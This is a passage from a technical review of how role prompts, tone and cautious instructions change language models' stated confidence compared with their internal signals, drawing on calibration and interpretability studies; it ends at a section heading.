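Xu and colleagues conclude that stated confidence depends more on stereotypes about the persona than on actual performance. For the expert and the layman, the wording of the prompts weakens that conclusion. To get answers, they began the prompt with "You are a" and named the role. To measure confidence, they described a third person, A, who had the role, and asked the model how many questions A could answer correctly. A low number for the layman may therefore be a good prediction about A rather than a sign of the model's confidence in its own answers.

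Suppose a model gets 4 out of 10 GPQA questions right whether or not the prompt calls it a layman, and predicts a score of 4 when it has no role. Each question has four options, so a layman who guesses would get about 2.5 right, and the model predicts 3 when it is given that role. Then O is (0.3 − 0.4) − (0.4 − 0.4) = −0.1. By this formula the layman prediction is too low, although it is reasonable for a layman, and if the model made a mistake, it was in answering the questions better than a layman would.

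The demographic prompts used "you" for both the answers and the confidence, so this problem is smaller there. But "you" could still mean the character, as the character account of the auditor's hedges implies. The question "How confident are you?" is ambiguous in the same way after "You are a skeptical auditor", because the model could report its own estimate or what such an auditor would think.

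A single estimate for ten questions also doesn't show which questions the model doubts. If a role lowers the estimate from 7 to 4, the model may have come to doubt three particular questions, or it may have become a little less confident about all ten. Only doubts about particular questions would help someone checking the answers.

Xu and colleagues also didn't compare an internal signal across roles. They used token probabilities to measure confidence only when the model had no role. Stable accuracy makes a large internal change less likely but doesn't rule one out. For example, the probability of the chosen option could fall from 0.9 to 0.6, and the model would still choose it.

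### Criticism, praise and irrelevant remarks

Zhang and colleagues compared stated confidence with an internal signal while changing the tone of the prompt. They placed a short remark before the questions in eight tasks with fixed answer options. One critical remark was "You don't know anything about logic, reasoning, math or grammar. That's total crap." In the other two, they told the model that its last answer was "full of mistakes" and that its earlier responses "were totally wrong". The praise included "You are a genius" and "Your last answer was perfect." A third group of remarks, such as "Yesterday I talked to my toaster about philosophy," had nothing to do with the task.

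| Text added to the prompt | Mean stated confidence (0 to 10) | Correlation with option probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.43 | 0.27 |
| Criticism | 8.61 | 0.15 |
| Praise | 8.81 | 0.13 |
| Irrelevant remark | 8.65 | 0.18 |
| Request that confidence match the softmax probabilities | 8.40 | 0.22 |

All three kinds of remark raised stated confidence and weakened its link to the option probabilities, both to a statistically significant degree. The request to match the probabilities had no significant effect on either.

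An insult raised the model's stated confidence about as much as the irrelevant remark about the toaster did, so the cause may be the extra text rather than the criticism. Without the irrelevant remarks, Zhang and colleagues could easily have credited the whole change to the user's attitude. Studies of auditor prompts also need a control with irrelevant text, because a role prompt adds text too.

The study tested the remarks on only three of its 30 models: Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Llama-3.1-8B. These names match the base versions in the study's model list, which have had no instruction tuning. An instruction-tuned model might react differently to an insult.

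The results also don't show whether the remarks changed the option probabilities. In a separate test, the researchers removed the request for a confidence score from the prompts. The average option probability in base models rose from 0.57 to 0.62 with one prompt and from 0.60 to 0.62 with another, while accuracy stayed the same. Tuned models showed no significant change. So parts of a prompt that have nothing to do with a role can also shift internal confidence slightly.

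Being criticized is also different from playing a critic. The insults were about the model's general ability and gave it no reason to doubt any particular answer, whereas a critic looks for specific faults in someone else's claim. *Not One Belief* (2026) tracked the probability a model gives to "True" when asked whether its own answer is true. Over a conversation, that probability barely moved when the user agreed or asked again, and changed mainly in response to contradiction. A critic role that leads the model to write specific objections might therefore change its internal confidence even if a general insult would not.

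### Hedged wording and instructions to be cautious

A claim's wording can also affect the answer. In *Navigating the Grey Area* (2023), Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto added phrases such as "I think" and "I'm sure" to questions, and found that models were less accurate after expressions of certainty than after hedges. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, interprets such results as a sign that models' confidence scores imitate the language of their training data. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) uses a similar method, inserting "possibly" or "certainly" into statements of fact. People often give an auditor claims that already contain hedges, so a researcher has to keep the claims' wording fixed while changing the role. The wording of the confidence question has to stay fixed too, because *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that stated confidence varies with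 how the question is phrased, though less so in larger models.

In *SteerConf*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2025) told models directly how confident to be, using prompts at five levels from very cautious to very confident. As reproduced in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026), the cautious prompt includes the instruction to "avoid giving a wrong answer with high confidence", and the very cautious prompt adds an instruction to "tend to give low confidence on almost all of the answers".

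On an object-counting task, the very cautious prompt lowered some of GPT-3.5's confidence scores much more than others. With the ordinary prompt, answers given 100 percent confidence were right only half the time. With the very cautious prompt, answers given 100 percent were right about 90 percent of the time, and those given 10 percent were right about 10 percent of the time. AUROC rose by 29 points from about 0.50.

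This result supports the idea behind the tracking account, that a cautious prompt can bring out doubts the model normally leaves unstated. However, it comes from one model on one counting task. Long lists are harder to count, so the model could have given them lower scores based on their length, without using any internal sign of uncertainty.

SteerConf's main results don't show what a cautious prompt does alone, because the method combines the answers from all five levels:

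c = μ · κ_ans · κ_conf, where κ_conf = 1 / (1 + σ/μ)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the five stated confidences, and κ_ans is the share of the five answers that match the most common one. Suppose the model states 0.40, 0.60, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95 from the most cautious level to the most confident, and four of the five answers agree. Then μ is 0.73, σ is about 0.20, and the combined confidence is about 0.46. If all five stated confidences had been 0.73, the combined confidence would have been 0.58, because the formula lowers the result when stated confidence varies with the instructions.

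Averaged over seven tasks, SteerConf cut GPT-3.5's calibration error from 0.418 to 0.207. Part of the gain comes from agreement among the answers, which would help even if the prompts didn't mention caution. Zhou and colleagues also compared SteerConf with sampling five answers from one unchanged prompt, on five tasks where the models reasoned step by step. Varying the level of caution added a little information for GPT-3.5, where AUROC rose from 0.730 with the unchanged prompt to 0.754 with the varied ones, and considerably more for Llama 3, where it rose from 0.652 to 0.745.

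*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* reports lower calibration error than SteerConf on every model tested. Its method reads an estimate of accuracy from inside the network and adjusts the stated confidence to match. The network therefore probably contains information about its accuracy that SteerConf's cautious and confident prompts fail to bring out.

### Shy assistants and self-aware experts

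Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, compared the effect of assigning models several characters with that of simply asking them to hedge. They used a metric called cMFG to score how faithfully a model's stated confidence reflected its internal confidence, which they measured by agreement among sampled answers. Across 16 models and ten datasets, most models had an average cMFG of about 0.5 or less when the prompt didn't mention uncertainty. Asking them to hedge uncertain answers usually raised the score a little, and three other wordings of the request worked about as well.

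The researchers then tested five models with various characters and instructions added to the basic request. The scores below are averages over three sets of factual questions.

| Added to the basic request | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| A shy and bashful personality | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
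| A persona the model invents | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| A recent mistake caused by overconfidence | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Steps for reflecting on confidence | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.60 |

The shy assistant is the closest of these to a skeptic, since the model is prompted to be cautious and humble. It lowered the score in two models, raised it in one and left it unchanged in two. The researchers had tried five to ten wordings of each addition and kept the best, so an ordinary shy prompt would probably do no better. For the invented persona, the model had to design someone well suited to expressing uncertainty. This improved the score in four models, by at most 0.05.

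MetaFaith, the researchers' own method, has a language model write the prompts. Given a description of a strategy, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each wrote ten prompts for it. One strategy asks the model to reflect on its confidence before answering. Another describes the model as having high "metacognitive sensitivity", a psychology term for how closely people's confidence follows their performance. The most successful strategy combines that description with a list of hedges and the confidence each usually conveys, such as 0.87 for "highly likely" and 0.69 for "probably". It raised average cMFG by up to 0.24 over the basic request and left accuracy largely unchanged. In a blind comparison of 120 pairs of response sets, three annotators preferred the MetaFaith set 83 percent of the time.

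Some of these prompts assign a role, at least in form. One begins by telling the model that it is "an expert" with high metacognitive sensitivity. But it asks the model to match its words to its confidence, which means hedging some answers and stating others plainly, whereas the shy assistant is told to sound less sure in every answer.

The description of the expert accounts for only part of the improvement. On PopQA, GPT-4o mini scored 0.57 with the basic request, about 0.69 with the list of hedges added, and 0.75 with both the list and the description. In the four models Liu and colleagues tested this way, the list alone produced between half and just over three quarters of the gain.

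Even the score of 0.75 is hard to interpret, because a model that hedged every claim equally could also reach it. MetaFaith may well do better than uniform hedging, but cMFG alone can't show that. The annotators' preferences don't settle the question either, because the annotators judged which responses communicated confidence more helpfully and reliably, without measuring the model's internal confidence. In Liu and Cohan's later experiment, a similar prompt made hedges less informative, which gives some reason to doubt that MetaFaith does better.

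The choice of how to measure internal confidence can reverse a result. The basic request raised GPT-4o mini's score on PopQA from 0.50 to 0.57 when internal confidence meant agreement among samples, but lowered the score from 0.53 to 0.44 when it meant the probability of the whole answer. One likely reason is that an answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so adding hedges usually lowers it.

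Scoring may also fail on short verdicts, which matters for audits. On HaluEval, the task of spotting false answers, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.00 with all five simple prompts. A score that low would require it to sound completely certain of verdicts that all its other samples contradicted, or completely uncertain of verdicts they all supported. A scoring error seems more likely.

### A more cautious tone or better tracking?

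Suppose a model makes three claims, and its samples support them at rates of 0.95, 0.70 and 0.40. With no role, its wording suggests confidences of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.90. A shy prompt lowers these to 0.65, 0.65 and 0.60. Average faithfulness rises from 0.75 to 0.82, but the first claim still sounds only slightly more certain than the third. Another prompt produces 0.95, 0.75 and 0.45, lowering the stated confidence of only the second and third claims, so a reader can see which claim to check first. In the equation for hedging, the shy prompt raises only the intercept a, while the other prompt raises b, the effect of the model's own uncertainty.

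The same distinction applies when a model declines to answer. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) prompt a model to be humble without assigning it a character. Their prompt lists five principles, including to treat all topics with "respect and humility" and to make no assumptions without evidence. They also ask for a confidence score and tell the model that it gets 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". If p is the chance of being right, answering earns 2p − 1 points on average, which is more than 0.4 only when p is above 0.7. The point values therefore give the model a confidence threshold for answering, which a general instruction to be cautious doesn't do.

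After each "I don't know", the researchers asked the model for its best guess. This let them calculate the share of wrong answers it had withheld and the share of right answers it had given. Adding the two shares and subtracting one gives a score of 0 if the refusals are unrelated to errors and 1 if the model withholds every wrong answer and no right ones.

On PopQA, GPT-5 mini answered 29 percent of the questions when the prompt simply asked it to say "I don't know" if uncertain. It withheld 88 percent of its wrong answers but also 53 percent of its right ones, and scored 0.35. With I-CALM, it answered 56 percent of the questions, withheld 64 percent of its wrong answers and 19 percent of its right ones, and scored 0.44. Llama 3 8B answered only 0.2 percent of the questions when given the simple "I don't know" instruction.

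A still simpler method did better for GPT-5 mini, scoring 0.48. It kept the answers with the highest stated confidence until the same share of questions had an answer. But averaged over three models, I-CALM scored 28.7 percent higher than the best such alternative. Zong and colleagues found that the payoff for "I don't know" had the strongest effect, while the principles helped concentrate refusals on likely errors. A skeptical role might therefore work better if its prompt also specifies how sure the model must be before it accepts a claim.

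## Where in the network does stated confidence come from?

A role prompt that lowers stated confidence could change how the network evaluates an answer, or only how it puts that evaluation into words. Telling these apart requires knowing when the network evaluates the answer and where it stores the result. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) investigates this mainly in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google with 62 layers. The paper studies confidence ratings, so its results apply only indirectly to hedges.

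### Computed on request or stored in advance?

The researchers compared two hypotheses. The just-in-time hypothesis is that the network evaluates the question and answer only when a prompt asks for a confidence rating. The cached-retrieval hypothesis is that the network evaluates every answer automatically, stores the result in the residual stream at a token next to the answer, and retrieves it if a prompt later asks for a rating.

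The researchers first collected Gemma's answers to trivia questions, most only a few tokens long. They then showed it each question again with its answer and told it to choose one of ten confidence classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", without any reasoning. Gemma answered 77 percent of the questions correctly. Its confidence ratings had a calibration error of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71, so they contained some information about correctness that could be traced in the network.

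The two most important tokens in this prompt are the line break directly after the answer and the colon directly before the rating. Layers move information between tokens through a mechanism called attention, which lets a token take in information only from earlier tokens. The request for a rating comes after the line break, so it can't affect the activations there. If those activations help determine the rating, the network must have evaluated the answer before it reached the request.

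### Five interventions in Gemma 3

For the steering experiment, the researchers averaged the activations for 25 answers rated "Almost certain" and subtracted the average for 25 rated "No chance". All 50 answers were correct, so the resulting vector could not simply encode correctness. Adding it at the line break raised the model's ratings and subtracting it lowered them, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Steering also worked at the final colon, but only in layers 30 to 35. It had no effect at the token just after the line break, or at the colon before the answer, where the network produces the answer's first token.

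The researchers also checked how far steering moved the activations from their usual range. At the weaker of the two main settings, the steered activations differed from the originals no more than activations for different questions usually differ from each other. At the stronger setting, the difference was somewhat larger. However, similar changes at the neighboring token did not affect the ratings, so it is unlikely that steering changed the ratings through general disruption.

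Patching tests whether the activations at one token are enough to restore a rating. The researchers first replaced the input vectors of the answer tokens with averages, which removed the information about the answer. High ratings fell to the lowest class. They then restored the original activations at a single token in a single layer. Restoring the line break in layer 25 recovered 24.3 percent of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token recovered none. Restoring the final colon in late layers recovered nearly all of it, as expected, because the network computes the rating directly from that token.

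Noising tests whether the ratings depend on those activations. The researchers left the answer intact and replaced the activations at the line break with an average over 100 other questions. This only partly disrupted the ratings, so some of the information must reach the ratings through other activations.

However, the line break might store the answer's content rather than the network's confidence in it. To test this, the researchers swapped the line break's activations between questions. Activations from a low-confidence question lowered the rating of a high-confidence one, and the reverse swap raised the low-confidence question's rating. These shifts were larger than the disruption caused by swaps between questions with similar ratings.

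Finally, the researchers blocked attention between chosen tokens, using a shorter prompt that asked for a rating from 0 to 9:

| Blocked link | Ratings changed | Layers with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Line break can't read the answer | about 20% | 22 to 28 |
| Final colon can't read the line break | about 21% | 30 to 36 |
| Final colon can't read the question or answer | about 10%, the same as for an irrelevant token | none |

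The evaluation therefore seems to pass from the answer to the line break and then to the final colon, without being recomputed there. In the longer prompt with ten classes, blocking the direct link from the line break to the colon had no effect, but the information could still travel through the more than one hundred tokens between them. Blocking the links from the line break to all later tokens changed 20 percent of the ratings.

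Kumaran and colleagues conclude that cached retrieval is the main route but not the only one. They found similar results with numerical ratings, on mathematics and exam questions, and in Qwen 2.5 7B. In Magistral Small, a reasoning model, patching and swapping also worked at the line break, but noising it had no effect. Information about confidence was spread through the model's written reasoning, so it could still reach the final colon from there.

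### What does the network store?

The stored signal could be a simple summary of how probable the answer's tokens were. The researchers calculated six such summaries, including the average log-probability and the lowest one. Together they explained 10 percent of the variance in stated confidence. Adding the activations at the line break in layer 40 explained another 38 percent:

R²_unique = R²_both − R²_probabilities = 0.48 − 0.10 = 0.38

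This is good evidence that the ratings reflect a real self-evaluation based on more than the probabilities of the answer's tokens. It doesn't show that the ratings are independent of every other internal measure of uncertainty. The comparison used token probabilities, which depend on an answer's exact wording, and didn't include semantic entropy or agreement among samples. The 38 percent figure also depends on the probe, because one with different settings explained about 75 percent of the variance at the same token. The network may not use everything the probe found at layer 40, because that layer comes well after the ones where changing the line break had the most effect.

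The stated ratings may reflect a richer evaluation than the average log-probability, but they were slightly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75. Such rankings need some caution, because *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) found that the method of comparison can change which signal looks better, even for the same answers.

The experiments also don't explain hedges. The researchers used another model to confirm that none of the answers contained hedging words, which makes the result about ratings cleaner because the steering vectors should then capture confidence and not cautious style. But a hedge often comes before the end of the claim it weakens. When a model writes "hand-washing may reduce infections", it produces "may" before the claim is finished, so the stored evaluation of a finished answer can't be the source of that word.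 *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that confidence stated after an answer is modestly better calibrated than confidence stated before it, which also suggests that the finished answer adds information. A model auditing someone else's claim is in a better position, because the network can evaluate the whole claim before it writes its first hedge.

The prompts assigned no role either. Kumaran and colleagues list this as a limitation. They say that telling a model to respond "uncertainly" might change the activations at the line break, or only the later step that produces the rating.

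### Why the position of a role prompt matters

The backward direction of attention limits what a role prompt can change. If x_t is the residual stream at token t, each layer computes

x_t,next = x_t + f(x_1, …, x_t)

No token after t appears on the right-hand side. This holds in every layer, so text after token t can't change the activations there.

Let q be the claim and r the role prompt. The network forms an evaluation e at the end of the claim and later turns it into a stated confidence c:

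Role after the claim: e = E(q), c = R(e, q, r)

Role before the claim: e = E(r, q), c = R(e, q, r)

If the prompt states the hand-washing claim before telling the model to judge it as a skeptical auditor, the instruction can't alter the evaluation the model has already stored. If the model is then asked only for a quick rating, a lower number must come mainly from how the network reads out that evaluation. If the instruction comes first, it can affect the evaluation, the readout or both.

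The argument is weaker when the auditor writes at length, because each new sentence adds tokens at which the network can evaluate the claim again. For example, the model might write that the hand-washing trials were small and then use that objection in its verdict. The blocking experiments ruled out a fresh evaluation only at the token before a short rating given without written reasoning. A late role prompt therefore leaves the first evaluation unchanged but may still change the final judgement.

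Most applications put the role in a system prompt, before everything else, which makes the source of any change hard to identify. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) found that prompting a model to play historical characters left its internal representation of truth largely unchanged. An auditor prompt at the start might likewise leave the stored evaluation mostly unchanged, but that study didn't test auditor prompts.

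Two audits of the same answer can also start from different evaluations, depending on whether the application continues the conversation or starts a new one. If a model answers without a role and the user then asks it to audit the answer, the stored evaluation predates the role. If a program instead copies the answer into a new conversation that starts with an auditor prompt, the network processes the answer again with the role already in its context.

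Comparing the two positions gives a partial test. A model might state a confidence of 0.9 in a claim with no role, 0.6 with the role after the claim and 0.5 with the role before it. In that case, the role can lower confidence by 0.3 without changing the stored evaluation. The other 0.1 might come from a changed evaluation or from the greater distance between the role prompt and the request for a rating. To test this, a researcher could copy the activations at the end of the claim from the run with the role first into the run with no role. If the rating fell, the role had changed something in the stored evaluation that affects stated confidence.

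### Parts of the network that inflate confidence

Even if the stored evaluation is reasonable, later processing can distort it. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the components that make models state high confidence in wrong answers. They tested two small instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on PopQA, MMLU and NQOpen (a set of questions people typed into Google). The models answered each question, then rated their confidence from 0 to 99.

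The researchers measured the tendency toward high ratings as the average logit of six high numbers, from 70 to 99, minus the average logit of six low ones, from 0 to 30. They then replaced each of the model's wrong answers with the correct one, keeping the rest of the prompt the same. They selected the cases where this sharply lowered the model's confidence and estimated how much each connection between components contributed to the drop.

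A small part of the network accounted for most of the effect. Qwen has about 528,000 connections in this analysis and Llama about 693,000. Keeping only the 3,000 most important ones preserved at least 70 percent of the effect. Removing those 3,000 eliminated 74 to 79 percent of the models' preference for high numbers on PopQA and NQOpen. The components that mattered most were in the middle and late layers and were largely the same across question sets.

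To reduce overconfidence, the researchers steered the ten most important components at the last token before the rating. At the best steering strength for each test, calibration error fell substantially:

| Model | Questions | Before | After steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | PopQA | 0.492 | 0.111 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | MMLU | 0.281 | 0.188 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | PopQA | 0.570 | 0.020 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MMLU | 0.171 | 0.074 |
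| Qwen2.5-7B | PopQA | 0.647 | 0.068 |

These gains don't show that the models became better at recognizing their errors. Lowering every rating toward the model's average accuracy also reduces calibration error, and steering may have worked partly in this way, because it subtracted the same vector from every answer's activations. Platt scaling, a standard method that remaps the stated numbers without changing the network, reduced Llama's calibration error on PopQA to 0.008.

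Another experiment suggests that the circuit responds to whether an answer is the model's own, and hardly at all to whether it is true. Qwen had answered "architect" when asked for Henry Feilden's occupation. The researchers tried the correct answer, "politician", as well as "priest", which is plausible but wrong, and "board game", which makes no sense. Over many such questions, the correct answer lowered the preference for high ratings by 8.50 logits, a plausible wrong answer by 7.71 and an unrelated phrase by 8.68. This pattern probably arose partly because the researchers kept only questions where the correct answer had already made the model less confident. When the correct answer raised confidence, they found a different circuit, which shared none of its ten main components with the first.

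The overconfidence circuit also shared only about three of its ten main components with the circuit that retrieves facts. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the overconfidence circuit may add a default level of high confidence, regardless of what information the network has about the answer.

A skeptical role could lower stated confidence by weakening this default. For an overconfident model, that would improve calibration even if the role didn't help the model identify doubtful claims. In the equation for hedging, it would raise the intercept a and leave b unchanged. The circuit acts just before the rating, so a role prompt could affect it whether the prompt comes before or after the claim. The researchers didn't test any roles, but they reworded the confidence question in three ways. The main components were fairly stable, with between six and eight of the ten staying the same. Their influence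 depended on the prompt, with the average effect of inserting the correct answer varying from 3.35 to 10.63 logits.

We should be careful about combining these results with those from Gemma 3 27B, a larger model. Cacioli reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters give near-maximum ratings more than 90 percent of the time when simply asked for a percentage. A strong tendency to give high ratings by default may therefore explain more of the stated confidence in small models than in large ones.

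### Confidence as readiness to commit

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) proposes that stated confidence mainly reflects whether the model is ready to commit to an answer, rather than how likely the answer is to be right. The study tested four models that answered without written reasoning (Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B) and four reasoning models. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence. In a separate prompt, it then chose whether to show its answer to a user or withhold it and say "I don't know".

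For each confidence measure, the study calculated

gap = AUROC for the decision to withhold − AUROC for correctness

A positive gap means the measure predicts the model's decision better than it predicts whether the answer is right. On multiple-choice SimpleQA questions, Gemma 4's stated confidence predicted its decision with an AUROC of 0.80 and the correctness of its answer with an AUROC of 0.53. Stated confidence had an average gap of 0.16 across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating format. For option probabilities in the models without reasoning, the average gap was 0.015, which could be due to chance.

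If a model withholds every answer it rates below some threshold, its ratings will predict its decisions well even if they only estimate correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that option probabilities could predict. In the models without reasoning, the remainder still predicted whether the model withheld an answer (median AUROC 0.64), but not whether the answer was correct (median 0.49). Kumaran argues that if stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder would predict neither.

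That holds only if the noise affects the rating and not the decision. A quiz player who overestimates her knowledge of geography will rate her geography answers highly and also stand behind them. Her ratings will predict her decisions better than they predict her accuracy, and if the part that tracks accuracy is removed, the remaining error will still predict her decisions. But her ratings are still estimates of whether she is right. The results fit this explanation as well as they fit a separate signal for commitment.

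The network's activations similarly predicted its later decision about withholding an answer better than they predicted whether the answer was correct. Kumaran trained probes on the token directly after the answer, before the model had seen the prompt about withholding. In Gemma 4, the best probe for the decision had an AUROC of 0.94, while probes for correctness reached about 0.66. In Gemma 3, the figures were 0.95 and 0.64. At the last token of the question, before the answer, Gemma 4's decision probe reached only 0.68, so most of this information appeared once the network had an answer to evaluate. Part of the difference between the two kinds of probe is unsurprising, because the network's activations determine its decisions, while the truth of an answer depends on facts the network may not contain.

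Steering experiments in Gemma 4 provided causal evidence that both stated confidence and option probability can influence whether the model answers. Kumaran took the direction associated with stated confidence, removed the part it shared with option probability, and added the rest at the last token of the decision prompt. Steering toward low confidence made the model withhold more answers, and steering toward high confidence made it withhold slightly fewer. Kumaran plots these effects but doesn't give exact sizes. Steering along the part of the option-probability direction not shared with stated confidence also changed decisions, in line with earlier findings in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026).

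### What would a skeptical role change?

If stated confidence measures readiness to commit, a skeptical role might lower it by raising the standard an answer has to meet, without changing the model's estimate of whether the answer is true. Kumaran's study tested something close to this with two versions of the decision prompt. One was neutral. The other told the model to be very careful, warned that some questions had no correct option, and said it was "better to be safe than sorry". Both prompts came after the answer, so neither could change the evaluation stored there.

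The score in this table, like the one for I-CALM, is the share of wrong answers the model withheld minus the share of right answers it withheld.

| Model and questions | Withheld, neutral | Withheld, cautious | Score, neutral | Score, cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, SimpleQA | 46% | 68% | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 4, SimpleQA | 3% | 15% | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 35% | 72% | 0.17 | 0.20 |
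| Qwen 3, SimpleQA | 10% | 9% | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Gemma 3, MMLU-Pro | 75% | 83% | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Gemma 4, MMLU-Pro | 4% | 6% | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4o, MMLU-Pro | 47% | 73% | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Qwen 3, MMLU-Pro | 32% | 31% | 0.24 | 0.22 |

In three of the eight cases, caution raised the share of answers the model withheld by more than 20 percentage points. The score changed by about 0.03 or less in seven of the eight. Caution mostly changed the model's criterion for voicing doubt and had little effect on its sensitivity to errors.

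A score can stay stable even when the model gets worse at choosing which answers to withhold. With the neutral prompt, Gemma 4 withheld 5.0 percent of its wrong SimpleQA answers and 2.1 percent of its right ones, so it was more than twice as likely to withhold a wrong answer. With the cautious prompt, it withheld 16.9 percent of its wrong answers and 14.1 percent of its right ones, so withholding was a much weaker sign that an answer was wrong.

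For GPT-4o on SimpleQA, the cautious prompt made doubts a weaker sign that an answer was wrong and endorsements a stronger sign that it was right. The error rate among withheld answers fell from 48 percent with the neutral prompt to 43 percent with the cautious one, while the error rate among answers it did not withhold fell from 30 to 20 percent. A user who wants a short list of likely mistakes would do better with the neutral prompt, and one who wants a smaller set of safer answers with the cautious prompt.

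The cautious prompt differs from a skeptical role because it asks for a decision about the model's own answer and gives the model a reason to doubt the options. An auditor usually judges someone else's claim, so its confidence could apply to either the claim or its own verdict. A model could be ready to commit to the verdict that the hand-washing claim is "not established" while its internal estimate that the claim is true remains high. If a user then asks how confident it is, a high number might refer to the verdict and a low one to the claim, so the user has to specify which one the model should rate.

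## Can a prompt move stated confidence without moving the model's estimate of being right?

If a skeptical prompt changes only how a model reports its confidence, the confidence it states should fall while its internal estimate of being right stays the same. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, by Miranda Muqing Miao and Lyle Ungar, comes closest to testing this. They tested three small model families, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, on questions about mathematics, general knowledge, trivia and common misconceptions. Their prompts told the models to be cautious or confident but didn't ask them to play a critic.

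### Separate probes for accuracy and stated confidence

Miao and Ungar used two prompts. One asked the model only for a solution, and the other asked it to rate, from 0 to 100, how sure it was that it could solve the problem, without solving it. They saved the activations at the last token of each prompt. The model had not written anything by then, so these activations can contain a prediction of success but not a judgement of a finished answer.

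To measure accuracy, the researchers had the model answer each question 50 times and calculated the share of right answers. A linear probe then predicted that share from the model's activations. In the base version of Qwen, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with accuracy after the researchers grouped the accuracies into bins. On held-out questions, the accuracy probe explained up to 55 percent of the variance in accuracy, and a second probe explained up to 85 percent of the variance in stated confidence. So the activations contain useful information about the model's chance of being right, even when nobody asks it to rate its confidence.

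The researchers then compared the weights of the accuracy probe, w_a, with those of the confidence probe, w_c, by the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(w_a, w_c) = (w_a · w_c) / (|w_a| |w_c|)

A cosine of 1 means the two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. The cosine between the probes stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Two random vectors with this many dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 or -0.02, so the probes looked hardly more alike than random vectors. Miao and Ungar conclude that overconfidence is a failure of readout, meaning that the network contains the information it needs but doesn't use it when it states its confidence.

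### Eleven framings of the same question

To change stated confidence directly, the researchers built a steering vector from prompts. They asked for a confidence rating on each question using eleven versions of the prompt, ten of which had an added note. The most cautious note began, "You are extremely uncertain about your mathematical abilities," and was meant to produce ratings between 10 and 20. In another, they told the model to be "cautious and critical of your own reasoning". One of the confident notes began, "You are a capable mathematical problem solver." Without a note, the expected rating was 95 to 100.

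For each question, they took the average activation from the framings that produced ratings above 75 and subtracted the average from those that produced ratings below 25. They then averaged these differences over all questions Q that had ratings in both groups:

v = (1/|Q|) Σ_q [mean x(q, high ratings) − mean x(q, low ratings)]

Both averages come from the same question, so its difficulty and topic cancel out. The notes are the main difference between the two groups, so the design can't control for prompt framing, although Miao and Ungar say it does. The vector captures mostly what the notes changed, including any effect their wording still has at the end of the prompt. It is the closest published analogue of a skeptical tone, because a role prompt also changes the instructions while the claim stays the same.

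Adding or subtracting the vector had a large effect on average stated confidence, shown here in percent for TriviaQA:

| Steering strength | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.75 | 17.8 | 34.5 | 45.5 |
| −0.25 | 30.6 | 42.8 | 55.5 |
| 0 | 48.1 | 56.2 | 60.6 |
| 0.25 | 56.5 | 67.1 | 63.5 |
| 0.75 | 87.7 | 94.5 | 67.8 |

At a strength of 0.75, the added vector is three quarters as long as a typical activation. That is a big change, but Llama's rating also moved by 26 points between the much weaker settings of −0.25 and 0.25.

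A vector built only from mathematics problems also worked on the other question sets. It moved Llama's average rating on TriviaQA from 6.0 to 76.5. However, the unsteered average was 24.2 in that test and 48.1 in the one above, so some other difference between the set-ups also substantially affected the ratings.

Weak steering had less effect on instruction-tuned models. The tuned Llama fell only from 87.8 to 85.8 at a strength of −0.25, but dropped to 39.2 at −0.50. A mildly skeptical prompt might also have little effect on a tuned model's stated confidence, while a stronger one might lower it sharply.

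### Does the estimate stay the same?

These results show that stated confidence is easy to move, but not that the model's estimate of being right stays the same. Miao and Ungar don't report the accuracy probe's reading when the prompt contains a cautious note, and the note might lower that reading as well as the stated confidence.

Steering couldn't affect the answers in the main tests, because the researchers steered the model only while it was rating its confidence and measured accuracy in a separate run. When they steered a model that solved a problem and rated its confidence in the same response, its accuracy fell as the steering got stronger. The large steering vector may have disrupted the network, but the result suggests that steering can't always change stated confidence without also changing accuracy.

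We can work out what the steering vector does to the accuracy probe in the layer where it is added. Adding α·v to the activations changes the probe's reading by

Δ = α (w_a · v)

If w_a · v is zero, the reading stays the same. But Miao and Ungar don't report this product. They report a cosine of less than 0.04 between w_a and the confidence probe's weights, which can point in a very different direction from v.

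### Orthogonal probes can have correlated readings

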